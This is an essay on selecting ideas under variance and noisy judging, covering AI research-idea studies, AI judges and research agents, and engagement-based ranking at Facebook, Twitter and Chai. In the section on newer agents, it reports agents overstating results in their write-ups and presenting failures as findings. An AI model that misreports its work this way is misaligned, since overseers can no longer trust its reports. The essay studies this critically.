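Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) make the case for wanting many varied ideas, including bad ones, in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. A manufacturer would rather have 100 good units than one superb unit and 99 for scrap. A company looking for a new product should prefer one superb idea and 99 bad ones to 100 good ones, because it will develop only one or a few and can ignore the rest.

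They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The expected quality of the best one then depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much they vary. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the draws are independent, the expected best of n ideas is

μ + σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, as in the earlier selection formula.

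Suppose ideas from a consistent source average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, while ideas from an erratic source average 50 with a standard deviation of 15.

| Number of ideas | Expected best, steady source | Expected best, erratic source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 12 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 87.6 |

The steady source is better by 10 points for somebody who takes the first suggestion. The two sources are equal when the user picks the best of four ideas, and the erratic source is much better with 12. An advisor can therefore be worse on average and still be the better choice, as long as the user generates plenty of ideas and can identify the best one.

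Repeated ideas weaken this argument, because nine ideas called Build-a-Breeze Castle amount to one draw. A generativity score based only on the number of ideas would include all nine. But ideas with similar meanings can still differ widely in quality. In the 2026 study, GPT-4's ideas had higher average purchase intent than the students' ideas and about the same spread. Student ideas that were less similar to anything GPT-4 had suggested also tended to have lower purchase intent.

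Terwiesch and colleagues worry that breakthroughs may lie in the regions AI neglects. Their ratings show no sign of this, but they measure purchase intent, which is a poor way to detect breakthroughs. Kornish and Jones cite earlier research in which novelty lowered people's intention to buy, so a breakthrough could easily score badly. Similar ideas also tend to fail together, which is a stronger reason to value diversity. If a company backs five desk organisers and one fails, the others probably will too.

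### When a bad idea costs nothing

All of this assumes that bad ideas do no harm. Terwiesch and colleagues compare ideas to financial options and write that they can "never have a negative value", because people can discard the poor ones. The holder of an option to buy shares profits if the price rises and lets the option lapse if it falls. Larger price swings make the option more valuable, since the holder gets the gains and avoids most of the losses.

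This is the main justification for rewarding generativity. If a bad idea does no harm and a good one is very useful, an advisor should produce as many different ideas as it can, and it hardly matters whether any particular one is sound.

Sometimes people can screen ideas with little effort, and fairly reliably, before they commit to any of them. A team that wants a name for a toy can read 100 suggestions in ten minutes and reject 99 of them without harm. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can try a dozen ways to speed up a program and keep the fastest one that passes.

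#### Bad ideas that look good

People can only discard a bad idea if they recognise it as bad, so the 2010 paper includes a fourth factor, the group's ability to tell good ideas from bad. The 2026 paper leaves this factor out of its list, although its conclusion includes the point that a great idea is worthless if a mediocre one gets chosen. Girotra and colleagues found that people who first worked alone and then met were better at picking their best ideas than people who worked together throughout, but both were weak at it in absolute terms.

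Imperfect judgement can reverse the numerical example. Let r be the correlation between the judges' scores and true quality. The expected quality of the top-scoring idea is now μ + r × σ × m(n), which for 12 ideas gives:

| Correlation between scores and quality | Chosen idea, steady source | Chosen idea, erratic source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| 0.61 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.3 | 62.4 | 57.3 |
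| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| −0.3 | 57.6 | 42.7 |

The erratic source is worth having only if the correlation exceeds about 0.61. The comparison slightly understates its value, because big differences in quality are usually easier to spot. Still, variance is valuable in proportion to how well people can judge quality.

The 2026 study allows a rough check on how well they can. When different people rated an idea in its original and rewritten forms, the two average scores correlated at 0.53. If only noise in the ratings kept that correlation below 1, each score correlates at about 0.73 (the square root of 0.53) with the idea's underlying appeal. That would be high enough for the erratic source to win if the goal were appeal. If the goal is a successful product, appeal would also have to correlate with success at about 0.84, which is a lot to expect when raters see only a one-paragraph description.

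Screening by novelty would be worse still. Across the 400 products, novelty and purchase intent had a correlation of −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so keeping the most novel ideas would do no better on purchase intent than picking at random.

#### Screening that costs money

AI has made ideas very easy to generate, but people still have to judge them. Rating the 400 products took nearly 8,000 individual judgements from 200 people, and this was only a survey. Properly testing a research idea may require carrying out the project.

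Suppose the value of ideas has a standard deviation of $10,000 and assessing each one perfectly costs $200. The 13th idea raises the expected value of the best one by about $390, so it is worth assessing. The 23rd adds slightly less than $200, and the 101st adds about $35. An advisor that produces more than 22 ideas therefore only creates extra work for its readers, and rewarding it for volume would be a mistake even if every assessment were perfect.

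#### Claims that people act on

An idea for a toy harms no one while it sits on a list, but a false claim that comes with it can do harm as soon as someone believes it. Suppose a chatbot suggests building a toy from a brick and an old fan, and wrongly adds that the motor is safe for a four-year-old. A parent can decide not to build the toy, but a parent who believes the safety claim may not check it. In ThePrint's *ChatGPT is boosting human creativity, not killing it. Here is how*, Chung similarly lists feasibility checks and fact-checking among the steps that still need human expertise.

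People who ask for facts also usually read one answer rather than collecting a hundred and keeping the best. Average accuracy therefore matters most to them, and more variance only adds risk. The participant whom GPT-4o convinced about chemtrails, for example, had no other answers to choose from.

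## Research ideas that were rated novel and then tested

A research idea can sound original and still fail when someone tries it. Trying it may take weeks, so most evaluations only ask experts or an AI model how good the idea seems. Researchers at Stanford University had experts rate proposals from people and from an AI agent, then paid other experts to carry out some of the proposals.

### Proposals on paper

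Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They paid each researcher $300 to write one proposal within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas. The proposals had to be about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions, and had to fit one of seven topics, such as mathematics, safety or social bias.

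An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers, drafted 4,000 short ideas per topic and discarded near-duplicates, which left only about 200. It then compared the remaining ideas in pairs in a Swiss-system tournament and put forward the ones that won most often. The study's first author also picked 49 of the agent's ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the agent's own 49 picks.

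A language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The agent's picks averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that could be chance. Most of the human participants thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the human ideas were not their best work.

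Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Training an agent on these scores would therefore reward it for exciting proposals but barely for feasible ones.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked how well one half's scores predicted whether the other half would put an idea in the top or bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 71.9% on the same test for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers could see experimental results.

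### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 other researchers, within topics those researchers had chosen. The participants spent an average of 103 hours each writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

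| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

*The effectiveness score was a prediction before the experiments and a judgement of their results afterwards.*

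The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before testing, but lower on all four afterward. On the later review form, the average AI idea scored between 3 and 5 for effectiveness, where 3 means that a method does about as well as existing ones and 5 means mixed results. Both groups finished well below an overall score of 6, which marks a paper as barely good enough for a major conference.

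This kind of test is expensive, so discarding a bad idea isn't free if someone has to test it first. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. With 100 hours of work per idea, that comes to roughly $2,850 before computing costs, whereas rating an idea on paper took two to four reviews at $25 each.

### Did the AI ideas really turn out worse?

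Across the 43 projects, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. But when each idea counts as one data point, none of the differences between the two groups' final scores is significant.

Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation in quality between ideas. This requires ideas that score well on paper to also tend to score well later, and they mostly didn't. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two scores was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. If both scores vary by similar amounts, subtracting one from the other adds noise when their correlation is below 0.5.

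On effectiveness, the AI ideas led the human ideas by 1.17 points before the experiments and trailed them by 0.66 points afterwards, a relative loss of 1.83 points. With 43 projects, a loss of 1.83 points is large enough to distinguish from chance, but a gap of 0.66 points is not. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether they were worse in the end.

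The test that counts each idea once is safer than the one that treats all 181 reviews as separate data points, in which the human ideas are significantly better on every score except novelty. Four or five people reviewed each project, and if its method failed, they probably all marked it down, so their reviews are not independent.

#### Regression to the mean

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. A very high score is usually partly luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. This is a real concern here because the first ratings were so noisy.

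The ideas in the follow-up also happened to have unusual effectiveness scores before anyone ran an experiment. In the original study, the average was 5.48 for AI ideas picked by the agent, 5.57 for AI ideas picked by hand and 5.10 for human ideas, so the AI ideas led by less than half a point. Among the ideas that people later carried out, the AI ideas averaged 6.00 and the human ones 4.83, a lead of 1.17 points.

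If the extra lead was all luck, new ratings of the same proposals would have put the AI ideas ahead by only 0.4 or 0.5 points. Regression to the mean would then explain 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83 points, or about two fifths. Something else would have to explain the remaining point or so, which might not be statistically significant on its own.

Novelty gives a cleaner comparison. The AI ideas that people carried out averaged 5.78 for novelty before the experiments, close to the averages of 5.62 and 5.78 for the two full sets. The human ideas were also close to their original average, so chance high scores at the start can explain little of any later drop. The AI ideas still lost about a point of novelty after the experiments, while the human ideas lost almost nothing.

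### What the first reviewers overlooked

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Nearly all the later reviewers discussed the actual results, which were often disappointing. A method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, did not do markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

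The finished projects also revealed problems that reviewers could have found in the written proposals but rarely did. Some projects compared the new method only with very simple alternatives, used different metrics from earlier work or needed a lot of computing power. One AI proposal included an experiment on a dataset that doesn't exist.

Some AI proposals also called for more work than people could deliver. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that there was no manual evaluation. Human raters were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones, mostly to save time and money. Leaving out those six hardly changes the results, so the replacements explain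 little of the fall in scores. But they do show how a proposal can earn a higher score with one sentence describing a study that would take months.

The first ratings also predicted poorly which AI ideas would do well. Among the 24 AI ideas, excitement ratings from before the experiments had a correlation of −0.32 with those from after. With so few ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.09, so the true correlation may be zero. The highest correlation on any measure was 0.17, for effectiveness. Even with that correlation, the top-rated of 12 ideas would on average be only about 0.3 standard deviations better than a random one.

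### HindSight: scoring ideas by later papers

A less demanding test is to give a system only older research, ask it for ideas and check whether researchers later published something similar. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) did this with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The model generated 200 ideas on ten AI topics, such as image generation and AI agents. Jiang gave it papers published before June 2023 for half of the ideas and only the topic's name for the other half, then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025.

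To match ideas with papers, HindSight uses a language model trained on scientific papers to convert each idea, and each paper's title and abstract, into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. For each idea, HindSight finds the 20 most similar papers and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The threshold is so high because nearly all similarities between texts about AI lie between 0.91 and 0.98.

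Each paper that passes the threshold gets an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × top venue

HindSight rescales the citation count so that the least cited paper in the collection has 0 and the most cited has 1. The venue term is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it didn't. An idea's HindSight score is the impact of its best match, or 0 if no paper is similar enough.

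The median score of the ideas based on earlier papers was 0.403. A paper at a leading conference gets 0.4 from the venue term alone, so it needs only 0.003 from citations to reach that score. This requires a rescaled citation count of 0.003 / 0.6 = 0.005, or half a percent of the way from the least cited paper to the most cited. A paper outside those conferences would need a rescaled count of 0.403 / 0.6 = 0.67, or about two thirds as many citations as the most cited paper in the collection, and very few papers can have that many. The typical idea therefore scored about 0.4 because it resembled at least one paper from a leading conference, and that paper's citation count hardly mattered.

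Ideas in crowded fields have an advantage here, since each match is another chance to find a paper from a leading conference. If one in five papers comes from such a conference and the matches are independent, an idea with nine matches has an 87% chance of matching at least one, while an idea with three has a 49% chance. In Jiang's experiment, ideas based on earlier papers averaged 9.0 matches and the others averaged 3.3.

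#### The negative correlation with novelty

Jiang also had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rate all the ideas. For the 100 ideas based on earlier papers, the rank correlation with HindSight score was −0.29 for rated novelty and +0.25 for rated feasibility. For the other 100 ideas, the novelty correlation was −0.14, which could be chance. Qwen3-32B also rated those other ideas more novel on average (7.11 against 6.68), although their mean HindSight score was less than half as high. It gave one of them, a game-theoretic framework for alignment in systems with several AI agents, 8 out of 10 overall, but the idea matched no later paper.

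Jiang concludes that AI judges overrate ideas that merely sound new. That may be true, and the Stanford results also suggest it, but HindSight could produce a negative correlation even with a perfect judge. A truly novel idea differs from what most researchers are working on, so fewer papers will resemble it. An idea that nobody pursues within 30 months scores zero, whether it is worthless or ten years early. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it in order to measure how well ideas anticipate real research.

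The experiment was also small, with 200 ideas and a single judge. Llama's knowledge cutoff was December 2023, so its training data may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang describes the six months from June to December 2023 as a safety margin, but they would be one only if the cutoff were before June.

The outcome also partly measures people's reactions. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, who may cite it because it is useful, fashionable or wrong. Conference acceptance reflects the approval of a few reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Still, these researchers and reviewers could read about the results, so their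 reactions should be better informed than ratings of a proposal.

### Can an AI judge do better?

Developers would like AI judges to rate ideas because people are slow and expensive. The agent in the 2024 Stanford study already used one for its tournament. When Si and colleagues tested this judge on pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the new ideas, it agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time, and the four other AI judges in the study agreed less often. An AI judge that agreed with people more often might still not be very useful, because people's ratings poorly predicted how the ideas did when tested.

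Newer AI judges still have basic weaknesses. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gave 14 models 502 two-option questions and found that swapping the options changed many models' answers. Its accuracy score therefore counts an answer only if the model gets it right in both orders. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared untested rewrites of 26 research ideas with the originals, which their authors had carried out. A judge that saw only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten of the 26 pairs, and letting it look up literature did not prevent this. Some of those untested rewrites may in fact have been better.

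It can help to rate novelty and quality separately. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had several systems propose ideas for 100 research problems and used automated judges to score them. The ideas that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced without special guidance scored high on novelty but much lower on quality, a pattern the researchers call "novel-but-empty". Selecting on novelty alone would favour such ideas. But both scores are opinions about proposals, so they don't show which ideas would have worked.

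In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, so the results show what a researcher would have missed by trusting the rankings. Three AI models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new.

The models' first choices matched the judges' highest-valued experiment more often than random picks would have. But Kanke could not show that these choices were better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. The models did forecast which experiments would succeed more accurately than a base rate would. The outcomes here also depend partly on AI judges, although these judges had seen results.

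### What newer agents can do

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and its successors are much better at research, so their ideas may well work more often. But the Stanford studies also tested the reviewers, and a reviewer reading a proposal from a 2026 model still has to guess how the experiments will turn out. A more capable model can presumably also write a more convincing proposal, whether the idea is good or bad.

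The biggest change is that agents can now carry out the work themselves. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, computing power and $3,000 in model credits. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

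The agents' main problem was poor judgement about evidence rather than their ideas. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, and originality got the highest mark in one review and the joint highest in the other. But the agents tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Testing ideas with little time or data can therefore also eliminate good ones.

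Feedback from AI reviewers did not make either paper good. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. It flagged many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell from these results whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise good work or just reject everything.

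Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into similar problems, so the problems were not unique to Claude.

#### Results and descriptions of results

The research group Epoch AI set agents the harder goal of inventing a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2%.

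The models' write-ups overstated these results, as the article's subtitle notes: "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Anyone judging the agents by how impressive their reports sounded would have overrated them, and Epoch could correct the overstatement only because it measured the improvement itself. Agents don't always oversell their results, though. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents dropped several attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

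Human review can also give a misleading impression if developers publicise only the papers that pass. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) instead reported all four of their attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth passed human and AI review at an experimental venue for AI-written research.

#### Better than the experts, with a score to aim at

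*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of current agents. It gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The models and experts only decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip.

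A model's multiplier is the computing time used in the best human attempt divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same result. A model that needs 10 hours where the expert needed 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring computing time, have doubled relative to the experts' more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

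After each experiment, the model received its solution's results on one set of data, but its final score came from a separate set that it never saw. That score is a measure of truth, because neither confident writing nor a novel idea could raise it unless the solution worked.

The tasks also explain why AI does so much better on TasteVal than on the other tests. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear feedback. Because they chose the problems themselves, TasteVal does not test the ability to pick interesting ones, which they consider part of research taste. Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly newer version of the model that reached 2% in Epoch's test, had a multiplier of about 1.7 on TasteVal. The models seem to be good at improving a number and worse at finding a new approach or deciding when a question is settled.

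Test results can also guide the search for ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, runs them and builds on the ones that work. Within ten rounds, it found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method, and cut the time for another training task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Using the results to train the model that proposed the ideas worked less well. This improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas. Rewarding ideas for their test results can therefore also make them less diverse.

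### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof. Lean, the most widely used program for this, requires a theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language. It checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. Lean rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however convincing the argument sounds.

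In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem shows that for yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

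With a checker like Lean, a system can discard thousands of bad attempts using some computing time, even if they sound better than the good ones. Prompting methods have no equivalent, so someone has to run the experiments, choose fair comparisons and decide whether a small improvement is real. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weakest at these judgements.

Lean checks whether a theorem's proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is interesting. This did not matter for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because researchers had wanted an answer for years. A system that invents its own conjectures could produce many correct theorems that nobody needs. Mathematicians would then have to judge which ones are worth reading. A rating of how novel each theorem seems might be useful then, since they would already know the theorems were true.

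## Ranking by replies: Facebook's 2018 feed and Chai's chatbots

No program can check a social media feed the way Lean checks a proof. Platforms sort posts by how people are likely to react, and in January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that got people talking to one another. In 2023, Chai Research described chatbots that chose each reply by how likely it was to keep the user engaged.

### Thirty points for a comment

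Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and start "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He argued that talking to friends is better for people than passively watching videos. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) gave examples of posts that would now rank higher, such as a friend asking for travel recommendations or a news article that prompts lots of discussion. Posts that merely goaded people into commenting would still rank lower.

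Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to internal documents cited in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

Its engineers put together a points system in little more than a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the weights for the first half of 2018:

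| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant, and earned 30 points, if it contained at least five different tokens (words or parts of words). Facebook could multiply the points by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. A short insult from a stranger could earn a post 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends if those counted in full. The points did not depend on the commenter's mood or on whether the post was true.

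Facebook based the weights partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write in response. So the weights were partly an estimate of generativity. Many people surveyed said they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough text still earned 30 points.

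### Angry comments count too

At first the change did much of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using the site each day. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

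Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people say had attracted 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its news videos and articles on self-care had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti also said that "fad/junky science" was doing well. BuzzFeed had a reason to complain because it had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's own researchers were finding similar problems.

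They reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), they also found that people reacted angrily much more often to political misinformation, false health claims and anti-vaccine posts. Showing people more posts from their friends seems to have improved the feed, but favouring posts likely to draw comments and reshares made it worse.

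Some publishers and politicians also changed what they wrote. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. If they are right, the ranking did more harm than the simple model of selection can account for. That model assumes a fixed set of posts to choose from, but publishers and parties on Facebook could see which posts did well and produce more like them.

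### What happened when Facebook removed points

The documents also describe the effects of changing the formula, which are better evidence than a correlation between anger and misinformation. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or reshare it. In early tests, weakening this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

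Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the points score. Any attempt to correct the score was therefore judged by its effect on the score, and could be rejected for reducing the angry comments that had inflated it.

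Some employees saw the limits of the narrower fix, which covered only political and health posts. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document, sets out a one-month test of removing the boost from all posts in countries at risk of violence. The software that identified political posts missed many of them in those countries, so the narrower fix would miss them too.

The angry reaction gives the clearest result. Facebook counted it as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half by 2020, then cut it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Their activity may have stayed the same partly because the angry reaction was rare. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each it added only about 3% as many points as likes did.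 Merrill and Oremus don't say how much misinformation fell, so the result shows only the direction of the effect.

Facebook could also halve a post's score when its software classified the post as harmful. This worked for an average post with a few hundred points, but not for the highest-scoring posts. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so even after halving, those posts had enough points for the top of the feed.

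#### Facebook's replies

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and the company had a team to deal with this. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotes and argued that a researcher's proposed fix can do more harm than good.

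Clegg is right that a company need not adopt every proposal, but this is a weak defence of the points for anger. Employees had first proposed removing them more than a year before Facebook did, and the removal apparently did not reduce activity on Facebook. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

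### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

There is a reasonable case for ranking by engagement, since people use ranked feeds more. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, quotes a Facebook employee who wrote in 2018 that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. Perhaps people enjoy arguments, and an angry feed gives them what they want.

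Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown that person, based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

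The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

Yet participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though it chose political tweets they wanted less.

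Asking people what they want also has a drawback, because a feed built from their answers might be more one-sided as well as more pleasant. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by the answers and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's ranking. A larger pool of tweets, however, could have contained more civil posts from opponents.

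It is also uncertain whether a feed changes people's attitudes for long. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which different rankings had no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months. But an experiment that changes only some users' feeds can't detect the effect of political parties rewriting their posts for everybody.

#### Why replies are a poor signal

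Replies may be a worse guide to people's wishes than other kinds of engagement. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values Americans say they hold, such as tradition or caring for others, with those expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their own values, with average rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For the posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats.

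People often reply because they disagree, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which users argue with posts they dislike and X then shows them more posts like those. They did not test this causally, and they had little data on replies, which made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. That would be about 65 of the 961 actions they analysed.

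Platforms can reduce this kind of content without making the site less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports on a two-month study of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one ordered chronologically, and one that limited the influence of extreme users by ranking very frequent posters lower and making toxic posts less likely to appear. People who used the third feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

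A post's toxicity doesn't determine whether it is true. Milli et al. and Epstein et al. measured anger, hostility and values, but did not check whether the posts were accurate. The evidence that rewarding posts for the reactions they got spread falsehoods comes from Facebook's internal research.

### How Chai trained for engagement

A feed can only choose among posts people have written, but a chatbot can write several replies and choose one. Chai's app lets people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company made these characters more engaging. The company started with GPT-J, an open language model that is small by current standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies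 bland.

They then needed examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to label them would have been slow, and outsiders may not know what a user finds engaging. So the researchers took labels automatically from what users did:

- **Continuing.** A reply counted as good if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. In the simplest version, one message was enough.
- **Retrying.** A reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
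- **Stars.** A reply counted as good if the user gave it enough stars out of four.

These labels were plentiful. Chai Research wrote that its models sent over 70 million replies a day, which produced about 14 million retries and 6 million conversation endings but only 700,000 star ratings.

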